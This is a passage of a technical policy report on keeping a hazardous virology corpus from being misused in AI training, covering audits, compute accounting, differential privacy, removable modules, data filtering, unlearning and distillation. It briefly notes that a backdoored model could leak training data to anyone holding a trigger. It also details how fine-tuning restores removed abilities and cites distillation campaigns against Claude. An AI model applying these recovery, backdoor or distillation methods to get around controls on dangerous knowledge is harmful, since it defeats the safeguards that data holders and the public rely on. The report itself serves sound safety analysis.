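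The auditor must also see the training data, weights, code and checkpoints, all of which a zero-knowledge proof would hide. If the institute does the audit itself, it learns the developer's trade secrets. If it appoints someone else, another party gets a readable copy of a hazardous corpus. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Outside the cluster, the auditor would receive only hashes. This solves much of the confidentiality problem, but the parties must still agree on who runs the cluster.

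### Accounting for all of a developer's computing

Even a flawless proof of how the vaccine model was trained would not show that the data was used for nothing else, because a commitment prevents the developer from swapping the data but not from copying it. An ordinary proof is worse than an enclave in this respect. Whoever constructs the proof needs the dataset in readable form, because every training step enters the calculation. Unless the institute constructs the proof itself or has this done inside an enclave, the developer must hold a readable copy of the data, which the institute would rather avoid.

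The developer could also offer proofs for its other models. If each came with a proof like that of Akgül and colleagues, tied to a dataset that excludes the corpus, the institute would know that none of those fine-tuning runs had used the original records. But reworded records and answers from the vaccine model would count as new records, so the proofs would not rule out their use. The proofs would also not cover a forbidden model, because a developer that had trained one would not disclose it.

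The no-other-use claim therefore requires evidence about runs that the developer has not declared. Reuel and colleagues discuss ways for owners of AI chips to show that the chips were not used for a large unreported training run. Chips could sign statements about the programs they run. Alternatively, owners could save hashes of the weights at intervals, together with a transcript, and an inspector could check these on a neutral cluster. Owners would also need to show that other heavy workloads, such as climate simulations, were not disguised AI training. Finally, somebody has to know which chips exist and where they are, which might require secure identifiers, measurements of signal delays, or visits to data centres.

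Such a system would let an inspector account for a developer's chip-hours instead of conducting an open-ended search. The inspector adds up the chip-hours the developer had available, subtracts those that verified workloads used, and asks about the rest. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which verified workloads account for 7.1 million. The remaining 100,000 chip-hours are only 1.4% of the total, far too few to hide a frontier pretraining run. But Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights in about four and a half hours on one GPU, and 100,000 chip-hours would be enough for more than 20,000 runs of that size.

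Accounting for computing therefore works much better for detecting the secret training of a very large model than for detecting the fine-tuning of an existing one on a small, valuable corpus. To catch the fine-tuning, the accounts would have to be nearly complete and include rented machines. The inspector would also have to check the data in every declared run, where small additions would again be hard to find.

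Little of this is ready for use. Reuel and colleagues report that existing chips lack suitable firmware, that the overhead may be too high for the largest clusters, and that nobody has yet built a neutral cluster that is trustworthy enough. They also warn that the same mechanisms could allow far-reaching surveillance of chip owners, and suggest limiting them to checks that the owner chooses to start. A single institute could hardly persuade a large developer to open all its data centres in return for one corpus. Governments have more leverage, and an inspection system they set up for other reasons could also give data holders some of this evidence.

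## Limiting what a model learns from each record

An attestation or a proof can show that the developer followed the agreed training procedure, but a model trained that way may still repeat a confidential laboratory record word for word. Differential privacy changes the procedure to put a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished weights, mainly by adding random noise during training. This protects individual records well but does much less to restrict the data to a particular purpose.

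### The definition in numbers

Suppose D is a dataset and D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many slightly different models. Let M(D) be the model that a training procedure M produces from D, and let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that reveal a certain password. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

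Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers often set δ at or below one divided by the number of records.

With δ at zero and ε at 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a record has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the password in that record, training with the record raises the chance to at most 7.4 in a million. The protection is weaker for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's record was in the training data. Someone who is 50% sure that it was could become up to 88% sure after studying the model.

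The limit loosens quickly for groups of records. Removing one record can change an outcome's probability by a factor of up to e², so removing ten can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. An outcome with a chance of one in 485 million without those records could be certain with them. The model may not have learned that much from the ten records, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

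### Training with noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to predict that example better. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient.
2. The program clips each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
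3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry, divides by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
4. It updates a running total of the privacy loss, because each step reveals a little more about the data.

Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides most of what remains. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, use a common way to keep the total in the fourth step. It measures the loss per step with a parameter α, which sets how much weight very revealing outcomes get. For T equal steps:

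ε = T × (loss per step at α) + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 steps, each with a loss of 0.001 at α = 10, and δ is 0.00001. The first term is 1 and the second is about 1.3, so ε is about 2.3. The program tries other values of α and keeps the smallest ε. The calculation doesn't use the model's size. Abdolmaleki and colleagues got the same ε of 2.92 for networks with about 100,000 and 11 million weights.

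*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing a separate gradient for every example takes considerably more memory and time than ordinary training. The noise also makes very large batches worthwhile, because the program adds it once per batch and it has less effect on a larger batch.

### What counts as one record

The definition leaves open what a "record" is, so the developer has to choose a unit of protection. The same ε promises very different things depending on that choice. For the virology institute, the options would look like this:

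| Unit | What the guarantee limits | What it may leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | The effect of about two pages of text | A paper that fills ten sequences |
| Document | The effect of one paper or laboratory report | A result that appears in several documents |
| Person | The effect of everything from or about one person | Facts that many people's data have in common |
| Contributor | The effect of the institute's whole corpus | Only what other contributors' data also teach |

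A paper of about 10,000 tokens fills roughly ten sequences. If the developer guarantees ε = 2 per sequence, the bound for the whole paper is ε = 20, a factor of about 485 million. By the same calculation, guaranteeing ε = 2 for the paper would take ε = 0.2 per sequence, which requires much more noise or much larger batches.

### VaultGemma and private fine-tuning

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, still seems to be the largest language model publicly known to have been trained with differential privacy from start to finish. It has 1 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, gives a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

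The report compares its scores (in per cent) with those of two models trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

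Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe. The gap is largest in factual recall, where VaultGemma scores almost three quarters lower.

Google also gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages and found no sign that it had memorised any of them. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested it on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. The researchers could not check whether Google had trained VaultGemma on these passages. Even if it had, the result would not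 breach the guarantee, which treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

With larger models, developers can limit differential privacy to fine-tuning. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, with 512-token sequences as the unit of privacy. They then had it write encyclopedia articles on AI topics, most of them newer than its original training data, and measured what share of its statements the real articles supported. The share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. It was 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 taught the model nothing measurable about these topics.

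Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised parts of its pretraining data. This matters less to the institute, whose corpus would be the fine-tuning data. There is also commercial interest in the approach. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a workflow for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

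### Why a capability survives the noise

Differential privacy is meant to hide individual records while keeping general patterns. Brave, a browser company, gives the example of an advertising model that should learn that people who visit scientific pages respond to scientific advertisements, but not that Ali visited a particular page on 26 February 2024. A capability is also a general pattern. A model becomes good at virology by learning regularities that recur across hundreds or thousands of records, and differential privacy preserves them.

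In VaultGemma's training, clipping limits how far one sequence can move the sum of the gradients to at most C in any direction. The noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.61C, and outsiders don't know which sequences were in the batch, so one sequence is hard to detect. But if 1,000 sequences push the weights the same way, they can move the sum by up to 1,000C, while the noise stays at 0.61C. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, it can generally provide it.

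The developer could therefore train the vaccine model with record-level privacy, keep every promise about ε, and still produce a model with the broad knowledge of viruses that worries the institute. It could also build a second product on the weights. The guarantee would still hold for that product, because nothing anyone does with the finished weights alone can reveal more about a record than the weights already do. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier compression method that relies on this property. The method trains a large model privately, uses it to generate synthetic text, and trains a smaller model on that text without adding further noise. The smaller model learns the task, and the original records keep the same protection.

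The institute might ask for its whole corpus to be the unit of protection. Suppose training without the corpus has a 5% chance of producing a model with a dangerous level of knowledge. If ε is 0.1 for the whole corpus and δ is negligible, adding the corpus can raise that chance to at most 5.5%. But the same bound applies to every outcome, including a model good enough to help vaccine researchers. If the chance of that was also 5% without the corpus, it too can rise to at most 5.5%, so the institute's data would barely improve the chance of a useful model. At ε = 2, both chances could rise to 37%. The method cannot allow the useful capability while blocking the dangerous one. If the model learns the same things from other contributors' data, it may still be useful, but it would have been just as useful, and as dangerous, without the institute's data.

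### A single secret or a rare record

A defender of the method could reply that the dangerous part of a corpus may be much rarer than the useful part. Suppose thousands of records describe how viruses behave in general, and one contains an unpublished measurement the institute wants to keep secret. Record-level noise should then hide the measurement while the model still learns how viruses behave in general.

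An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues found that adding noise during training keeps a model from learning rare details. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise at ε = 30, it needed to see a fact 60 times per pass. With more noise, at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions. The experiment was small, and these thresholds would be different in a run with VaultGemma's huge batches.

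The institute would have to make sure that the secret appears in few records. A measurement mentioned in a laboratory notebook, two emails and a draft paper is already in at least four. If the institute can find all of these records, it can delete them before training, which is simpler and gives complete protection. Adding noise is more useful when nobody knows which records are sensitive, or when all of them are, as with patients' files.

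Noise also removes rare information that the approved use needs. A diagnostic model might fail to learn about a disease that only three patients in the dataset have. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models tend to make false statements instead of leaving out what they failed to learn. This could be dangerous in a medical product. The researchers link the false statements to the noise, which spreads the model's predictions over more possible words.

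Differential privacy can enforce one kind of purpose limit well, a ban on using a model to learn about individuals in its training data. A hospital might let a company train a model to detect depression but forbid anyone to use it to find out about a particular patient whose records were used. With the patient as the unit of privacy and a small ε, the noise added during training limits the forbidden use and leaves most of the approved one intact. This protection lasts even if the company publishes the weights, when access controls no longer help. But it would not stop an insurer from using the model to screen applicants for depression, because screening relies only on the general pattern.

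### Checking that the developer added the noise

Noise makes a model worse, so a developer has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it. A developer may also leave it out by mistake. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that reported that part of Apple's differential privacy system was running with the protection switched off.

An auditor has to check the training itself, because testing the finished model cannot confirm that the protection is as strong as claimed. An attack that extracts data can show that the protection is weaker than claimed, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a published test in which attacks showed that ε was at least 1.6, while the claimed limit was 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that,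 under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest developer can build a model that passes every outside test but reveals the training data to anyone who knows a hidden trigger.

Shamsabadi and colleagues do this with a zero-knowledge proof. The developer commits to the dataset and to a secret random number, the auditor contributes a second random number, and the two numbers together determine the noise added during training. The developer therefore can't choose the noise, and the auditor can't work it out and subtract it. The developer proves that it selected the examples, clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the weights as agreed.

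For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the proof took about 100 hours, and the model was 91% accurate with a certified ε of 0.55. Stopping after four hours gave 80% accuracy and an ε of 0.18. Even these times were possible only because the developer trained a simple statistical model on features that a network trained on public images had already extracted. The proof also doesn't cover what the developer did to the data before committing to it. If the developer had copied one person's details into many records, the certificate would still be valid, but that person would have little protection.

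The newer VeriDP system can prove that training was private for a full image network with 11 million weights. Using a single processor core, Abdolmaleki and colleagues took about 86 minutes to generate the proof for 20 batches and five milliseconds to check it. At that rate, proving 10,000 batches would take about a month, and the network is only roughly a hundredth the size of VaultGemma.

Ge and colleagues use an enclave instead, in a design for older GPUs that have no enclave of their own. An ordinary GPU computes and clips the gradients, while an enclave on the main processor keeps the official copy of the weights and generates the noise. The GPU must submit its result before it learns the noise for that step. The enclave then secretly decides whether to recompute the step, with a probability p of 10%. If the developer cheats in m steps, the chance of catching it is:

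1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

That is 10% for one step, 65% for ten and 99.5% for 50. Private fine-tuning of versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another language model, took 4.4 to 14.9% longer with checks than without them. Running everything inside the processor's enclave would have taken eight to nine times as long. The largest models had only around 350 million weights, and each run used a single GPU.

A developer could still cheat in a few steps. When Ge and colleagues simulated a developer trying to improve its model, cheating in 50 steps raised scores by less than one point on most tasks, and by at most 2.3 points. Membership tests, which try to tell whether a given record was in the training data, detected no measurable extra leakage. But a developer that used those steps to expose one particular record could, in the worst case, increase the privacy loss hundreds of times. The certificate is therefore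 stronger evidence against cheating to improve a model than against cheating to expose a chosen record.

The design also gives the ordinary GPU a readable copy of the dataset, so the developer could train anything else on it. The institute would do better to run the private training program on newer GPUs that have their own enclaves. The measurement the institute checks before releasing the key would then cover the code that clips the gradients and adds the noise, and the developer would not receive a readable copy of the dataset.

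## Keeping a capability out of unapproved versions of a model

Because differential privacy leaves broad abilities in place, the virology institute could write its purpose limit in terms of an ability. Under this limit, only the version of the model that vetted laboratories use may learn virology from the corpus. The developer would offer the public a separate version without that ability.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues for this kind of split. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who means harm, and its wording doesn't reveal which. A provider could check who is asking, for example by requiring a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He considers separate models the most robust way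 to withhold knowledge but impractical, because a provider might need dozens. He suggests instead putting each sensitive subject into its own part of a single model, an approach nobody had tested for this purpose when he wrote.

### Four ways to make the versions

The developer can choose between four procedures. With data filtering, it trains each version from scratch and leaves the virology data out of the public one. With branching, it trains one base model without the virology data, then fine-tunes a copy on that data for the vetted laboratories. Instead of fine-tuning a copy, it can leave the base model unchanged and train a small LoRA adapter for each subject. With unlearning, it trains the model on everything, then trains it further to remove the unwanted ability. The fourth procedure is to train on everything but steer each subject into a module that the developer can later remove,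 much as FlexOlmo does with its experts.

The costs differ most when the developer wants many versions. The table compares them for five versions: a general one and four that each add one sensitive subject.

| Procedure | Computing for training | What the developer has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Five ordinary training runs | Five full models |
| Branching with full copies | About one run | Five full models |
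| Branching with adapters | About one run | One model and four adapters |
| Unlearning | About one run | Five full models |
| Removable modules | About one run | One slightly larger model |

Filtering and branching fit the institute's rule best, because the corpus never affects the weights of the public version. With unlearning, the developer makes the public version from a model that has already learned from the corpus. All four procedures, like FlexOlmo, require the institute to trust the developer to serve the full version only to approved customers.

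### How GRAM works

The most thoroughly tested design with removable modules is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start from an ordinary language model, in which text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a large block of weights that holds much of what the model knows. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is:

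h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Every batch of training text carries a label, which decides what the batch may change:

1. When a virology batch arrives, the core and the virology module process it together. The other modules are off and stay as they were.
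2. The training program always adjusts the virology module. It adjusts the core and the model's other shared weights only some of the time, with a probability the developer chooses.
3. A general batch always adjusts the core. For a share of these batches, the program also switches on one module at random and trains it, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
4. After training, the operator switches the virology module on for vetted laboratories and off for everyone else. If the developer wants to publish the weights, it deletes the module first.

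The virology module learns from every virology batch, so specialised knowledge tends to collect there. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) explains a similar effect in a related design with removable parts for individual sources. Once the removable part predicts a fact correctly, little error remains to train the shared weights on it too.

In the main test, the probability in the second step was 50%, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core, which every version uses. The public version would then carry some influence from the institute's corpus even with the module deleted. The institute could insist on a probability of zero, but in a small test this lowered the score on retained subjects to 0.88, compared with 1.04 when every such batch updated the core. Even at zero, some indirect influence could remain, because the core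 also trains on general text while a module is switched on.

### The compute ratio

Those scores are compute ratios, which compare a model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. Roland and colleagues record the baseline's loss, or prediction error, on each subject throughout its training. They then look for the point at which the baseline predicted a subject as well as the finished GRAM model does:

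compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the same loss / all baseline steps

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the public version predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000. Its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal public version would score 0 on virology and at least 1 on everything else. To find the matching point, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's loss L after s steps:

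L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α

A, s₀ and α are constants estimated for each subject. The curve continues beyond the end of the run, so a model that does better than the baseline can score above 1.

A model with a ratio of 0.6 is 40% behind the baseline in training steps, but it can be only slightly worse at prediction, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The ratio is therefore not the share of the ability that is left. If α were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a ratio of 0.61 would correspond to a loss only about 5% above the baseline's.

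### What "removed" means

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on about two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules and treated the other 44 as general data. The model had only 26 million weights. The table shows the average compute ratios. The last column gives the result after fine-tuning the model on a small sample of the forgotten topics.

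| Procedure | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. The branched models scored lower on forgotten topics, but they were also worse at general stories, so part of the difference may be because they were weaker overall.

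Scores on the forgotten topics stay well above zero. In the version that kept stories about aliens, the score on one forgotten topic, stories about a deadline, was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The filtered model had never trained on a story with that label, but it had learned grammar, vocabulary and how a children's story usually goes from the other topics, and some of those stories probably involved a deadline too.

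In one sample from the test, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. With the alien module on, he meets a small, glowing alien, and with it off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The second story is still competent, and it still explains the noise with strange visitors.

In this research, "removed" means that the model does about as well as one that was never trained on the labelled data. The institute could fairly conclude that the public version gains little from the institute's corpus, but not that it has little knowledge of viruses.

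### Virology, larger models and the saving

The second test used real text and a model with 800 million weights. The general data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and research papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

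GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on retained subjects and on forgotten ones. With the virology module fully on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Operators could turn a module partly on, which restored part of the ability and left general performance unchanged. Adapters did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time, but unlike GRAM, they got worse results when the researchers switched on all four together. This difference would matter to a laboratory with permission for several subjects.

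The researchers removed Lisp from the general code but don't describe removing virology from the web pages, which made up 83% of the training data. The public version could therefore still learn whatever virology those pages contain. This limits the whole approach for the institute, because it controls only its own corpus.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept virology as the only specialised subject. As the models grew, performance on the excluded subjects fell further behind the baseline, while general performance stayed close to it. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones also learn specialised content that other text does not provide. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. But the researchers trained each model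 only once at the two largest sizes, and a change in the training method made GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights unusually high. Models of that size are also far below the frontier.

GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that filtering did because one run replaced five. The institute wants only two versions, so it would save about half. The saving grows if users need different combinations of modules, since four modules can produce 16 versions from one run. Branching with adapters saves as much computing in training as GRAM does, and it keeps the corpus entirely out of the shared weights. For a single sensitive subject, I think branching is the more natural choice unless many of the labels are missing.

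### How quickly the ability returns

Once the public version's weights can be downloaded, anyone can fine-tune them on virology text. Roland and colleagues simulated this with about half a million tokens for each removed subject, roughly 1.3% of the baseline model's training data on that subject. Unlearning had looked effective beforehand, but fine-tuning mostly reversed it. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The researchers describe this as a test against a "limited adversary" and expect that someone with much more data or computing power would partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

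An earlier study, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), measured how much text a full recovery takes. It used a forerunner of GRAM to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. That model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, and a model put through unlearning needed 13 million. The original training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery after filtering or after removal with the GRAM forerunner took a large share of that amount.

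The speed of recovery also helps show where the knowledge comes from. If an ability returns after very little fine-tuning, the model probably never lost what it learned from the original data, which would mean the institute's corpus still influences the public version. If recovery takes nearly as much text as the first round of learning, the knowledge comes mostly from the new text. The public version may then be just as dangerous, but not because of the institute's corpus.

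In the largest test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a safeguard added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

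O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". Anyone equipped to fine-tune a model could train it for longer at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that a fairly harmless research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. A specialist corpus like the institute's would be the sort of data an attacker lacks, so preventing a leak of the corpus could matter more than keeping its contents out of the public version.

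A newer result is much less encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding unlearning raised the number of tokens needed to 150,000. A third method, which regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting medical text, raised it to 2.09 million. That is 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

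The results probably differ so widely because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about specialised facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model trained on web pages predicts research papers, which can improve quickly just because the model adapts to how papers are written. In the Wikipedia study, the removed articles had the same format as the rest, and recovery took far longer. A data holder should therefore check which test a claim of durability rests on, because a low score for predicting a certain kind of text is weaker evidence than wrong answers to questions that matter.

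Some users won't need to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and a public version that can search the web could use published virology in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a provider could keep sensitive material in a database that the model can search only when serving trusted users. If the institute did this, its corpus would never enter any model's weights, but the model would learn less from the corpus than it would by training on it.

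### Abilities that cross the boundary

A more fundamental objection is that no procedure can confine data to one ability, because abilities overlap. Data approved for one use also improve the model at others, and data on permitted subjects teach it part of the forbidden subject.

GRAM's results support both points. When Roland and colleagues let all the batches on special topics update the core, performance on general stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97, but performance on forgotten topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. In another test, models trained on some unlabelled virology and other special data did better on general text than a model trained without any of it. The researchers attribute this to learning that carries over between subjects. The institute's corpus could similarly make the public version a better scientific assistant, a benefit the agreement did not authorize.

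Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles and could switch off what it had learned from any one of them. Doing so removed most facts found only in that article, but the model could still infer some of them from other articles, as could a model retrained without the article. Removing a source therefore cannot guarantee that a model loses all the information in it.

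Image models show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced unsafe images after training on data in which a filter had found none. When the training data was real web images, the rate of unsafe output was 23.1%. Unsafe images that the filter missed may explain some of this. But fine-tuning on entirely safe images also raised the rate in every model, and missed images in the fine-tuning data are unlikely to explain that increase.

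There is also good evidence that filtering training data can keep a capability out of a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from general web text but kept biology. When they removed whole documents, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, the fraction fell to one seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology than an unfiltered model and no worse at other subjects.

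These figures differ greatly from 0.61, though they don't use quite the same measure as GRAM's compute ratio. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford removed medical text wherever they found it, while Roland and colleagues removed only the labelled collections. Much of what looks like generalisation may therefore come from text about the forbidden subject that was left in the training data. As with GRAM, the gap widened as models grew, which suggests that detailed knowledge is harder to infer from neighbouring subjects than general skill is. It is less clear whether the same holds for models of biological sequences, the subject of *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

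The evidence so far favours filtering broad subjects out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that filtering can work for an entire scientific field but does not work well for a niche topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness. It leaves open whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. The institute would have a better chance of keeping virology as a whole out of the public version than of removing only its dangerous parts, but the public version would then also be worse at explaining vaccines to a student.

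### Missing and wrong labels

Every procedure depends on recognising the text that belongs to the restricted subject. The institute's own files are easy to label because their source is known. Other people's text about viruses is harder to label because it may be a paragraph in a history book or a comment in code. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English documents. In their own experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter misses less restricted text but removes more useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless.

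Removable modules have their clearest advantage when much of the training data is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 400 million weights by hiding the labels of half the training data. Filtering and branching had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights still learned the forbidden subjects, and the score on those subjects was 0.85. GRAM, which uses removable modules, processed the unlabelled text with the core and all modules switched on, and reduced that score to 0.60. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

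This is probably because a module that already specialises in virology responds most strongly to further virology text, labelled or not, and so absorbs most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the shared weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens. The leak also shrank as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

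However, a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. GRAM sends text to all modules only if the developer knows it is unlabelled. If a classifier labels a virology paper as general with high confidence, the paper trains the core directly, usually with the virology module off. The developer can reduce this risk by withholding labels when the classifier's confidence is low, but a high-confidence error still puts the knowledge into every version. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that go undetected, which would reverse the favourable trend seen in small models.

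## Copying through a model's outputs

Even if the developer keeps virology out of the public version, the vetted laboratories still have a version that answers questions about it. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train another model on them, a process called distillation. This gets around every control on the data themselves, because the second developer never touches the institute's corpus. The encryption holds and the attestations stay valid, but some of the knowledge in the corpus passes into the new model.

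### Teacher and student

A developer sends a large set of questions to one model, called the teacher, and stores its answers. The developer then fine-tunes another model, called the student, to predict those answers.

The student can learn from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next fragment a probability. Suppose the teacher is continuing "The antibody binds to the" and gives "spike" 70%, "receptor" 20% and everything else 10%. The text shows only the one word that the teacher picked. If the student's developer can see the probabilities, it can train the student to match all of them by minimising:

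loss = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to fragment v, and the sum runs over all fragments. Each position in the text then carries far more information about the teacher.

### Three ways out of the approved model

The developer might distil its own approved model, as companies routinely do to make smaller, cheaper models for their customers. An engineer might use the vaccine model to write training examples for a general science assistant without thinking of this as a use of the corpus. No outsider would see this happen, and the developer has full access to the model's output probabilities.

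A customer may do the same in violation of the terms of service. The customer usually sees only the model's text output, and the developer can monitor for suspicious use. The institute has no contract with this customer, so it depends on the developer to notice and act.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the teacher without being monitored, read its probabilities and collect as many answers as they want. They can also skip distillation and fine-tune the weights directly.

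### The campaigns against Claude

The largest public cases involve customers. In February, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives far higher figures.

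| Company | February statement | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
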